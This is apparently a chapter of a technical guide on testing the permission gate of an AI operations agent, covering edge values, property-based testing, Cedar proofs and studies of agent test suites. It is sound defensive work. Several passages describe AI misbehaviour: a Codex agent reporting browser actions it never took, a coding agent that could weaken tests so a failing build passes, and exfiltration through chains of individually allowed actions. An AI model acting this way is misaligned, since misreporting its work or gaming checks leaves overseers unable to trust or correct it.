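They then took a version of the policy written as ordinary program code and removed its rules about combinations of actions. The reduced version still classified all 12 single actions correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight sequences. In one of their examples, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each action is acceptable alone, but the sequence can send private records to an outside service.

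The operations agent could do something similar by reading a log that contains customers' addresses and then including them in a request to the status page's host. The file rule would allow the read, and the host rule would allow the request. To stop this, the gate needs a record of what the agent has read and a rule about what it may do afterwards. Tests that present one request at a time with an empty history would pass with or without that rule.

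## Choosing test inputs: edge values, generated cases, exhaustive checks and proof

A unit test shows what the gate does with one input, but in live use the gate will receive thousands that nobody tried. How well passing tests predict its behavior on those depends on how the programmer chose the test inputs. A few well-chosen values are enough if the code treats similar inputs alike. A proof can cover every input, but only for a mathematical model of the code.

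### Equivalence classes and edge values

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a program should treat in the same way, so that one member can stand in for the rest. The age of an approval falls into three classes: less than 0 seconds (dated in the future), 0 to 600 seconds, and more than 600 seconds. Tests at −60, 300 and 900 seconds cover all three, but they would miss a gate that rejects an age of exactly 600 seconds, which the rule allows. Programmers therefore add edge values, the inputs on either side of each limit: −1, 0, 600 and 601. If the clock measures fractions of a second, they should also try 600.5, because code that rounds down to whole seconds would accept it.

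Tests need ordinary values as well as edge values. *Teralizer* (2025), which describes a way to turn unit tests into more general ones, gives the example of an absolute-value function that checks whether $x \ge 0$. If a fault changes that condition to $x = 0$, a test with the input 0 still passes, although positive inputs now give negative results.

Both kinds of value generalise only if the programmer has found all the classes. Nothing in the two-thirds rule distinguishes a group of 50 engineers from a group of 49, but a threshold calculated with 0.66 instead of 2/3 first goes wrong at 50. A programmer who picks inputs only from the written rule will miss a class like this, which exists only in the code.

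### All 125 combinations of three approvers

Sometimes the classes are few enough to test every combination. Suppose each of the three on-call engineers is in one of five states: their approval is absent, valid, badly signed, expired, or signed for another action. Three engineers with five states each give $5^3 = 125$ combinations. The gate must accept those with at least two valid approvals. There are three ways to choose which two engineers have valid approvals, with four possible states for the third, and one combination in which all three are valid:

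$$3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$$

The gate must reject the other 112. A short loop checks them all:

```python
from itertools import product
from ops_agent import may_switch
from test_helpers import approval_in_state

NAMES = ["asha", "tomas", "mei"]
STATES = ["absent", "valid", "bad signature", "expired", "other action"]

def test_every_combination_of_three_approvers():
    accepted = 0
    for states in product(STATES, repeat=3):
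        approvals = [approval_in_state(name, state)
                     for name, state in zip(NAMES, states)
                     if state != "absent"]
        allowed = may_switch(approvals, now="02:16")
        assert allowed == (states.count("valid") >= 2), states
        accepted += allowed
    assert accepted == 13
```

The last line detects missing test cases. If someone deleted "expired" from the list of states, every remaining combination would still pass, but the total would fall to 10 and this check would fail.

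The loop also finds a defect that the earlier quorum tests miss, where code rejects the whole request as soon as it meets one flawed approval. The gate should ignore the flawed approval and count the others. Otherwise, one expired approval from Mei could block a switch that Asha and Tomas have both approved. The defective code rejects nine of the 13 combinations that the gate must accept.

The test is conclusive for this model of the states, because the gate is deterministic and the loop tries every combination. But each state is an equivalence class. One badly signed approval represents every possible bad signature, so the gate also needs the published signature test vectors. The model also leaves out two approvals from Asha, an approval from someone who is off call, and an approval that Tomas withdraws while the gate is counting. The number of combinations also grows quickly, to 625 with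 a fourth engineer and 244 million with twelve.

### Rules checked on generated inputs

When there are too many inputs to list, a programmer can use property-based testing, which means stating a general rule and letting a program generate inputs that might break it. The programmer describes the kinds of input to generate, and a library such as Hypothesis, for Python, creates them and checks the rule on each. Each of the three safety checks has a suitable rule.

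For signatures, changing any signed byte must invalidate the approval. The rule applies to the canonical bytes, because replacing a space with a line break in the original text can leave the signature valid. The example approval has 133 canonical bytes, each of which can change to 255 other values, so a loop could try all 33,915 single-byte changes. Generated cases add other approvals and changes to several bytes at once. But if the canonicaliser omits the target, these tests still pass, because the target has no bytes to change. A second test should therefore change a field before the code converts the approval to bytes.

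For quorums, removing an approver must never turn a rejection into an acceptance:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from ops_agent import quorum_met

PEOPLE = [f"engineer-{i}" for i in range(20)]

@given(signers=st.lists(st.sampled_from(PEOPLE), min_size=1),
       needed=st.integers(1, 20))
def test_removing_an_approver_never_helps(signers, needed):
    fewer = [name for name in signers if name != signers[0]]
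    if not quorum_met(signers, members=set(PEOPLE), needed=needed):
        assert not quorum_met(fewer, members=set(PEOPLE), needed=needed)
```

This test catches code that requires exactly the threshold number of approvers rather than at least that number. The programmer doesn't have to work out the right verdict for any case. But a lot of wrong code also passes, including a gate that accepts everything, so the tests with known verdicts are still necessary.

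A boundary check must never accept a path that resolves outside the permitted directory. The generator can build test paths from ordinary names, double dots and links. The test should not use the harness's own path-resolving function to find where each path leads. If that function ignored links, the gate and the test would make the same error, and the test would pass. A safer test carries out each accepted deletion in a temporary copy of the directories and checks that every file outside the permitted directory still exists.

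Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. One test allowed a 6% error in the width of the loop that a waiting aircraft flies. An inserted fault made the loop 24% too narrow, but the test passed because it calculated the expected width with the same function and the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected values from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 faults inserted in that part of the program.

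### How many faults generated inputs find

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, inserted faults into 40 projects and found that each property-based test caught about 50 times as many faults as the average unit test. Unit tests still caught more in total, presumably because the projects had far more of them. According to Canedo, the tests in that study caught 1,610 faults, of which unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests 467. In Canedo's own simulator, property-based tests caught only 3 of the 366 faults that the handwritten tests missed, while the handwritten tests caught 64 that the property-based tests missed. This was a single system, and its author wrote both sets of tests.

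Generating more inputs brings diminishing returns. In Ravi and Coblenz's study, 76% of the faults that property-based tests found appeared within the first 20 inputs. Random inputs also rarely hit faults at exact limits. If a generator picks an approval's age at random from the 86,400 seconds in a day, 100 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including exactly 600 seconds. *PROGRESS* (2026) reports that automatically generated properties detected 58% of 562 inserted faults but only 20% of those that altered a boundary condition. A team should therefore keep its edge values as explicit tests and use generated tests to look for classes of input it hasn't thought of.

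### Shrinking a failure and repeating it

A generated failure can be hard to read. The quorum test might first fail on eleven approvals from nine people with a threshold of eight. Hypothesis then shrinks the case, trying simpler versions and keeping each one that still fails. Here it should end with approvals from two people and a threshold of one, so the programmer can easily see that the code rejects two approvers when one is enough.

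The team must also be able to repeat the failure. A seed is the starting value for a random generator, and the same seed normally produces the same cases. Hypothesis' *Reproducing failures* warns that timing and other outside factors can still change the result. Changing the generator can also make an old seed produce different inputs, so the team should record the failing input as well as the seed.

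Hypothesis saves failing cases in a database and tries them first on the next run. But upgrading the library may invalidate the database, so Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* recommends writing important cases into the test as explicit examples. The library runs these before it generates any inputs and does not shrink them. A failure that took a million random inputs to find is then retested on every run.

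### Bernstein's matrix of tools and defects

Bernstein, an open-source Python program that schedules and supervises coding agents, shows how a small project combines these methods. Bernstein's *Testing & CI Hardening Reference* pairs each testing tool with the class of bug it should catch. These are some of the rows, in plainer words:

| Tool | Class of bug | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Broken hash chains, signatures that fail to verify after signing, changes in canonical bytes | A quick run on every proposed change, a deep run each night |
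| Schemathesis, which sends generated requests to a web interface | Server errors on unusual requests | A short list on every change, everything each night |
| CrossHair, which works out inputs that would lead down different paths in the code | Logic errors in small functions without side effects | Each night |
| Snapshot tests, which compare output with a stored copy | Accidental changes to the format of logs | Every change |
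| A network guard | Unit tests that contact an outside server | Every run of the unit tests |

The project added the last row after a unit test contacted a live server whose occasional failures blocked unrelated changes. When Hypothesis finds a failure, it also prints a patch that adds the failing case to the tests permanently.

The matrix makes gaps easy to see. The first row checks signatures only with a round trip, so it also needs tests with bad signatures. Quorums and file limits don't appear in any row. The nightly runs don't block the next day's changes, so developers can keep merging code while a deep test is failing. Bernstein has a single maintainer and is still in beta, so it is an example of careful practice, not evidence of what most agent projects do.

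### Comparing the gate with a simple reference

Differential testing gives two programs the same inputs and reports any disagreement. Suppose the team speeds up its gate by keeping running totals of approvals and restarts. A slow reference version could recalculate the totals from the full event list at each request. The test would generate random sequences of approvals, withdrawals, restarts and clock changes, and compare the two verdicts after every step. It might find that the fast gate fails to subtract approvals when they expire.

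Unlike a general rule, a reference implementation gives an exact verdict for every input. But when it disagrees with the check being tested, either could be wrong, and agreement is weak evidence if both contain the same mistake. The reference should therefore be simple enough for a second person to compare with the policy line by line.

### How AWS tested and proved Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids some requests. Cedar's authoriser allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers combined proof, differential testing and property-based testing.

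Cedar's developers first wrote a model of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The production version, written in Rust, is faster and has the error messages and file formats that users need. The model takes about 1,700 lines, with another 5,700 lines of proofs, while the production code has about 15,700 lines, including a parser that has no model. Because the model is executable, the developers could prove properties of it and also use it as the reference in differential tests.

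They proved seven properties of the model. A forbid policy always overrides a permit. A request is denied unless a permit applies. Every allowed request has a permit that applies. Reordering or duplicating policies doesn't change the decision. The authoriser can save time by loading only the policies relevant to a request without changing the decision. A policy accepted by the validator, which checks policies before use, never causes a type error, such as a size comparison between two users. Every function eventually finishes. Each property holds for every possible input to the model, which no number of tests could establish.

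The proofs don't cover the Rust code, so the developers test each part of it for six hours a day, usually on millions of generated policies, data and requests. Purely random inputs were of little use, because most policies referred to users or attributes that didn't exist and so tested only the error handling. The developers now generate a description of the data first and then build policies and requests to match it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false", which a new generator reduced to 9.7%.

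| Technique | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | Validator |
| Differential tests of the model against the Rust code | 10 | Authoriser (6), validator (4) |
| Property-based tests of the Rust code | 11 | Parser (6), validator (3), formatter (2) |

The totals aren't a fair ranking of the techniques, because the developers used the techniques on different parts of Cedar and at different times. Property-based tests found all three of their validator bugs before the developers finished proving the same property. Some of the bugs found by differential testing were errors in the model, not in the product. In one case, the two versions measured the length of a text in different units. Neither was clearly wrong, and the developers dropped the feature because it confused people.

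Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the generated tests missed despite running on millions of inputs a day. Three needed inputs too rare for the generators to produce. One of these made the validator run forever on certain policies, and the developers found it only because Lean requires a proof that every function terminates. Three more involved malformed input, which the generators never created, and the last three were in functions that no generated test called.

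### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

AWS now uses Cedar to authorise the tool calls of AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and evaluates it against the team's policies, and it blocks everything that no policy permits. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, also has a built-in Cedar handler, which Jinno (2026), in *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, tried out in July. The rule for the database switch could look like this:

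```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"SwitchDatabase",
  resource == Database::"backup"
) when { context.valid_approvers >= 2 };
```

The harness would still have to verify the signatures, count distinct engineers and pass the total to Cedar. Cedar's proofs cover the comparison of that total with two, but not whether the total is correct.

Cedar has no loops, and a program can translate its policies into logical formulas and check them for all requests at once. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that blocks bulk discounts on limited editions. Someone changes the rule to block them only for orders of more than 200. The new rule allows the discount on an order of 73, which the old rule would have blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more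 permissive, so nobody has to think of a test with 73 items.

Standard Cedar evaluates each request alone, so a policy cannot count restarts in the last ten minutes. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about earlier events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), using these conditions means giving up Cedar's automatic analysis. The conditions can also be subtly wrong. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, a $5,000 limit that adds up completed transfers allows all three, while one that adds up requests rejects the third. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that counts restart with each session. A team that uses such rules has to go back to testing with generated sequences, including some in which requests overlap.

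### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program follows its specification, so it doesn't catch errors in the specification. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model translated written requirements directly into Cedar policies, and 66% of the results were equivalent to the reference policy. With feedback from Cedar's checking tools, the figure rose to 89%. The remaining policies could be valid Cedar and still enforce the wrong rule.

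Translating a model into running code can also introduce faults. AWS tests whether Cedar's Rust code matches its model but has not proved that it does, and programs in other languages reach the Rust code through further layers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) records a flaw in Cedar's Java version that could change the type of data passed between Java and Rust. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026) describes incorrect equality comparisons in the same version. Tests that send requests through the Java layer and compare the verdicts with the model's could check for both kinds of defect.

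*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reduces this gap by running the Lean code itself as the gate. The paper proves that the gate allows a tool call only when the formal policy permits it. The gate also rejects a call if any relevant rule fails to evaluate, whereas Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, even one that would have forbidden the request. In simulated customer service tasks, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it carried out none.

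The specification was still a source of error. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, but two of the finished rules were stricter than the written policy and together stopped 164 calls.

The proof also assumes that the environment gives the gate true facts and routes every important call through it. Ordinary code turns database records into facts for the gate, and faults in that code blocked another 72 calls. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action. Sankar and colleagues found that it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations, which the gate accepted as evidence. For the operations agent, the equivalent facts are the time, the rota and where a path leads, and each needs its own tests.

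A proof about tool calls also doesn't cover what an agent can do without calling a tool. In another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues tested attacks that did harm through the agent's written reply. In the customer service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the gate and 30.2% with it.

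## How thoroughly agent projects test this code

Several studies from 2026 examine how well agent projects test their harnesses. They mainly measure coverage, which is the share of the code that runs during the tests, and the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detect. A safety check needs both measures because tests can run every line of it and still miss a serious fault.

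### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they reach, so full coverage of an `if` statement requires testing it with its condition both true and false. Suppose an `if` with no `else` removes expired approvals from the count. A single test with an expired approval runs every line but doesn't show whether the gate counts a valid one.

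DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for code whose failure could bring an aircraft down. Under MC/DC, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a gate that allows a switch if there are enough approvals, the target matches and the approvals are fresh, branch coverage needs only two tests, such as one where all three conditions hold and one with too few approvals. MC/DC needs four tests, one where all three conditions hold and one for each condition failing alone. The earlier table of signature tests follows the same pattern, with one flaw in each row.

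A mutation testing tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "at least" with "more than", and runs the tests again. If a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has detected the fault. After many such changes, the tool calculates

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{inserted faults that the tests detect}}{\text{all inserted faults}}$$

Here is a simple version of the two-approval check with two tests:

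```python
def two_approved(signers):
    distinct = set(signers)
    if len(distinct) >= 2:
        return True
    return False

def test_three_signers():
    assert two_approved(["asha", "tomas", "mei"])

def test_one_signer():
    assert not two_approved(["asha"])
```

Together the tests run every line and take both branches. The decision has only one condition, so they also satisfy MC/DC. The table shows the test results for three inserted faults. The first two result columns are for the existing tests, and the last two are for tests the programmer could add.

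| Version of the check | Three signers | One signer | Exactly two signers | Asha twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| "More than two" in place of "at least two" | Accept | Reject | Reject (wrong) | Reject |
| Duplicates counted | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept (wrong) |
| "At most two" in place of "at least two" | Reject (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Accept | Accept (wrong) |

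The existing tests detect only the last fault, so the mutation score is one third. Adding both tests raises it to 100% without changing coverage.

A perfect score is not always possible. Replacing `>= 2` with `> 1` makes no difference for whole numbers, so no test can detect the change. Somebody has to recognise this and leave the change out of the total. A perfect score also doesn't show that the check is complete. The function above gets a perfect score on every measure with all four tests, but it never checks whether the signers are on call. It would still accept Asha's approval together with one from Ravi, who left the rota last week. Coverage and mutation tools can't detect this omission because they only work on code that exists.

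### Model-dependent code in ten agents

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the test suites of ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output, because this code must handle replies that nobody can list in advance.

To find the code that depends on a model's reply, the analysis program marks every call to a model as a source and follows the reply through the harness. It counts any variable that holds the reply, any field taken from that variable, the result of any function that uses the field, and any statement that runs only when the field has a certain value. The program continues until it finds no more such statements. In the operations agent, the parser, the gate and the code that dispatches tools would count, but the code that reads the configuration at start-up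 would not.

On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches. The table gives the results for model-dependent code only.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
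| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| SWE-agent | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| Browser Use | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| PR-Agent | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

The average suite detected about a third of the inserted faults. Another 38.36% were in code that no test ran, and 25.92% were in code that the tests ran without failing. The tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the faults they reached.

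Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers give this critical code limited attention, but their comparison with the rest of each project is more mixed. In eight of the ten agents, line coverage was lower in the model-dependent code than in the project as a whole, but average branch coverage was higher (41.18% against 36.84%). Coverage also varied widely between agents. Without RD-Agent and GPT Researcher, whose tests cover very little of this code, average line coverage would be 53%.

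### Policy guards and mocked verdicts

Figures for a whole harness are little help in judging how well its gate is tested, so Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decisions from the model-dependent code and classified each by its purpose and kind of comparison. The tests reached every outcome for 25.57% of these decisions and no outcome for 49.86%.

Policy guards, which apply a rule about what the agent may do, had the best results of any kind of comparison, with 15 of 30 fully covered. Only 18.69% of size and threshold checks, the kind a quorum or a rate limit uses, were fully covered. Among the purposes the code served, orchestration, which steers the overall sequence of the agent's work, had the worst results, with 14 of 98 fully covered. Xiong and colleagues think this is because an orchestration decision often depends on a long history of earlier steps, which a test has to recreate.

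Thirty guards are a small sample, and the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from a third to two thirds. The figure may also make the testing of policies look better than it is. Xiong and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a mock. The operations agent's harness might contain this code:

```python
if gate(tool, args, state) == "allow":
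    run_tool(tool, args)
else:
    report_rejection(tool)
```

One test can replace `gate` with a mock that returns "allow", and another can use a mock that returns "reject". Together they cover both branches of the `if` without running any of the real gate's code. Both tests would still pass if the real gate accepted one approval instead of two, or permitted deletions outside the cache.

Like the earlier tests with `reject_all` and `allow_all`, these tests show only that the harness follows the verdict. A team can find out how well it tests the policy by checking the coverage and mutation score of the gate's own file, counting only tests that call the real gate.

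### Reusable test set-ups

All ten projects use mocks extensively, but a mocked reply often fails to reach the code the test is meant to check. It may first have to pass through a parser, a dispatcher and a session manager, each of which requires certain fields and state. If the mock omits any of these, the test stops early or follows an unrealistic path.

Kimi Code, a coding agent, has shared helpers for this. Some build complete model replies for common situations, such as a tool call or the end of a turn. Others play back valid sequences of replies or imitate the servers that the agent contacts. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, also has many mocks, but its developers organised them less systematically, so anyone writing a new test has to work out and assemble the set-up again. Xiong and colleagues think this difference partly explains the gap between the two projects.

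That reading of the two projects is plausible, but OpenClaw also has about five times as much code, which could by itself lower its coverage. Its mutation score is still the third highest of the ten. The operations agent has similar helpers, `signed_approval` and `approval_fields`, which build a complete, valid approval so that each test only has to specify what differs in its case.

Xiong and colleagues used the idea in a test generator called HarnessTester. It looks for model-dependent code that no test runs and has GPT-5-mini write tests for it. The instructions explain what a valid set-up requires, and the model can look up the definition of any class or function it needs to imitate. In two hours per project, line coverage of the model-dependent code rose by an average of 25.84 percentage points, about twice the gain of a version without this support.

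Coverage is only a means to finding bugs, so the researchers ran two further experiments. In the first, they collected 250 harness bugs that developers had already fixed and gave each generator the function or class to test. A bug counted as found if a generated test failed on the old version, passed on the fixed one and, on inspection, exposed the same fault. Even with the target specified, HarnessTester found only 43 of the 250 bugs, compared with 15 for the version without set-up support and 2 for the established generators.

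The second experiment used HarnessTester on 100 functions from each of the current codebases. Manual examination of every failure identified 122 genuine bugs, 34 of them already known. Developers had confirmed 69 of the 88 new ones by the time the paper appeared.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before it saves a history of its actions, it replaces passwords and other secrets with labels, but it missed secrets in a list inside another list. The generated test put a made-up secret in a nested list, saved the history and searched the file for the secret. The operations agent's log could have the same kind of bug if an approval or a tool's arguments contained nested lists.

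### What 157 projects test

Running each project's tests takes a lot of work, which limits how many projects a study can measure. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the code, documentation and test files of 157 open-source agents with at least 100 GitHub stars.

| What the project contains | Projects out of 157 |
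|---|---|
| Several routes to the same kind of action | 152 |
| Conventional tests | 137 |
| Tests aimed at security or safety | 95 |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 |

Complete mediation addresses the problem of overlapping routes. Of the 152 projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation and 106 had a sandbox, which confines the agent's actions to a restricted environment. Dai and colleagues did not establish whether these controls covered every route, so the 152 projects need checking but are not confirmed to be flawed.

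The counts also show only that tests exist, not how well they work. Dai and colleagues report that Browser Use has tests for blocking prohibited websites and filtering sensitive values out of its results. Yet Xiong and colleagues found that its tests ran only 28.30% of the model-dependent lines, and the secret in a nested list got through. The tests may still be good at checking what they cover.

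Only eight projects had tests for prompt injection (planted instructions) or similar attacks, which is few for programs that read so much outside text. This count makes the gap in harness testing look somewhat larger than it is, because a deterministic gate should reject a forbidden deletion whatever text led the model to request it, and developers can test that rejection without a hostile web page. But tests of the gate offer no protection when planted text leads the model to request something the rules allow.

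Dai and colleagues recommend giving every route to a powerful action a test that fails when somebody removes the check. This is mutation testing with one large fault, and a team can try it in a few minutes. In the operations agent, a programmer would replace the real gate with `allow_all` throughout the harness and run the whole suite. If every test still passes, no test depends on the gate.

### Bugs between the model and the harness

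Some bugs appear only when the model gives a particular reply and the harness handles it badly. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 255 such bugs among 3,037 actively discussed bug reports. The reports concern two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI.

Tests with a mocked model suit many of these bugs, because a test can store the reply that caused the failure and replay it on every run. In one CrewAI report, the model called a tool for questioning a "coworker" without naming one. The harness filled in the missing name with `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and the tool failed with an obscure error. In a Gemini CLI report, the model wrote a message containing backticks, punctuation marks that the command line interprets as the start of a command, so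 part of the message disappeared. A unit test could send the same reply through the harness and check that the tool receives exactly the text the model wrote. Unexpected arguments like these triggered 62 of the 255 bugs, and developers merged a change to the harness for 22 of them.

The most common symptom, found in 108 cases, is harder to test for: the agent produced a wrong result without a crash, an error message or an endless loop to warn the user. One Codex user reported that the agent described opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic, although it had no access to those tools and the harness had logged no such calls. A test could compare the agent's claims with the log, but ordinary code can't reliably extract every claim from free text. If the harness required the model to list its actions in a fixed format, a deterministic check could compare that list with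 the log.

The study probably underestimates how common silent errors are, because it includes only problems that a user noticed and others then discussed.

Users and developers also disagree about where to fix such bugs. One user, whose changes Codex had overwritten, proposed that the harness record a file's version and check it before applying an edit. A developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". The proposed version check resembles the configuration version in Asha's approval, and a unit test could have verified that check. If developers retrain the model instead, they need repeated model evaluations to see whether the problem occurs less often. Of the 67 bugs in which the model ignored an instruction, developers attributed 22 to the model and merged harness changes for 11.

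### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents now write a noticeable share of the tests in some projects. Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, studied ten TypeScript projects in which agents were especially active. Agents wrote the new tests in 16.4% of the commits that added any. (A commit in this sense is a saved set of changes to a project's code.)

These tests compare well with human-written ones in assertion count and coverage change. The median agent-written test had two assertions, while the median human-written one had one. Coverage changed by similar amounts, but this evidence comes from only 59 agent commits in three projects, and the results were inconsistent. In one project, agent commits raised branch coverage by an average of 0.183 percentage points and human commits by 0.008. In another, human commits raised it by 0.213 points and agent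 commits by 0.006. A commit can also add untested code along with its tests, so the change in coverage doesn't depend on the tests alone. Yoshimoto and colleagues did not measure mutation scores, so it is unclear whether the extra assertions detect more faults.

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also found that agents did well on edge cases. Without running the files, the study analysed 179,732 from agents and 24,941 from people. Agents used about twice the variety of edge values, with an average score of 0.62 against 0.32. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the human ones. Testing such values is useful for a gate, which has to handle cases such as an empty rota.

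The method finds only values written directly into a function call, so it misses an empty list that the programmer first stored in a variable. It found no negative inputs in either group, probably because Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, while the search rule looks for a single constant. A list of common edge values also omits those specific to a rule, such as an approval aged exactly 600 seconds.

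Jhanglani and colleagues also rated 85.37% of the agents' assertions as strong, meaning they check a specific result, compared with 88.08% of the human ones. They warn that this comparison is not valid, because their program did not recognise the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use, including the tests for the operations agent. Agents' files had more features that can make tests unreliable, such as random values and file access (0.41 per file, compared with 0.30 in human files), but the study reports no confirmed rate of unreliable tests.

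Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Much of this gap could reflect the kinds of project that use agents. When they compared commits within the same project, the difference was negligible in projects where agents had made 10 to 49 commits (27% against 24%) and small in those where agents had made at least 50 (36% against 28%).

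A test of the harness usually has to mock the model, so more mocks don't necessarily mean worse tests. Mocks do harm when they replace the part the test is supposed to check, or when they no longer behave like the real component. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), which evaluates mocks written by language models, therefore considers separately whether a test runs and whether it would detect the code using another component wrongly. For example, a generated test that supplies two approvals and a mock database, but asserts only that the turn finishes, would pass even if the harness switched to the wrong database or switched twice.

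### One author for the check and its test

None of these comparisons separates tests written by the code's author from tests written by someone else. For a safety check, that difference could matter more than the number of assertions. Suppose a model misreads "valid for ten minutes" as ten minutes from when the harness receives the approval, and writes both the check and its test that way. The check would accept an approval that had spent an hour in a queue, and the test would not catch the error.

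Coverage could be complete even if the code is wrong, and so could the mutation score, because mutation testing treats the existing code as correct. The NOMOS gate and its reference rules similarly shared a misreading. People make this mistake too, but a model can write a check and a hundred matching tests in a few minutes, and so many passing tests may make the check look well examined. Having a different model write the tests would help somewhat, although different models often make the same errors.

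A better safeguard is for a person to use the rule to write down the expected verdicts before seeing the code. The three checks in the operations agent need only a few dozen rows, like those in the earlier tables. A model can then turn the rows into test code and suggest more inputs, and the person decides the verdict for each new input.

A coding agent that can edit the tests creates another risk. If the team asks it to make a failing build pass, it can either fix the code or change the expected result. Changing "two approvals" to "one" in both the check and the test would leave every test passing and coverage unchanged. Tests have to change when the rules do, so forbidding all edits would be impractical. The team can instead keep the tests for the three safety checks where the coding agent can't edit them, run that copy on every build, and require an engineer to review any change to it.

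The build should also fail if a safety test disappears or no longer runs. The team can store a few faulty versions of each check, such as the three in the table above, in the same place and require every one to fail the tests. If a later edit removed the case in which Asha signs twice, the faulty version that counts duplicate signatures would pass the remaining tests, and the build would fail.

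## What a passing test suite establishes

Suppose the operations agent passes every test described so far. The team would like to conclude that no unauthorised action takes effect, meaning that the harness never carries out an action that the rules forbid. But the tests only show directly that certain code gave the expected results for certain inputs. Getting from there to the conclusion takes five premises:

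1. The expected results in the tests state the right requirement.
2. The inputs that the tests try stand for the inputs they don't try.
3. The tested code is the code that runs in the live agent.
4. Every route to a protected action passes through that code.
5. The keys, clocks and signers are as the tests assume.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. If one is false, the agent could carry out a forbidden action while every test still passes.

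### The right requirement: Ariane 501

A test compares the code's result with one that a programmer wrote down, so it can't reveal that the programmer wrote down the wrong one. This happened on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the engines began to ignite, the rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

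The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a leftover from a feature that let the ground crew restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need the function in flight, but the developers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

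The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted and the conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error, and it did. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never occurred.

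Trying more extreme inputs would not have helped much, because the developers already knew that a large value could cause this error. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing those values could never grow too large. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody writing tests from the specification had a reason to simulate it.

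The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The Board had the benefit of hindsight, but its conclusion is strong because a later simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the failure, and engineers could have designed the test from the flight plan alone, without suspecting where the fault lay.

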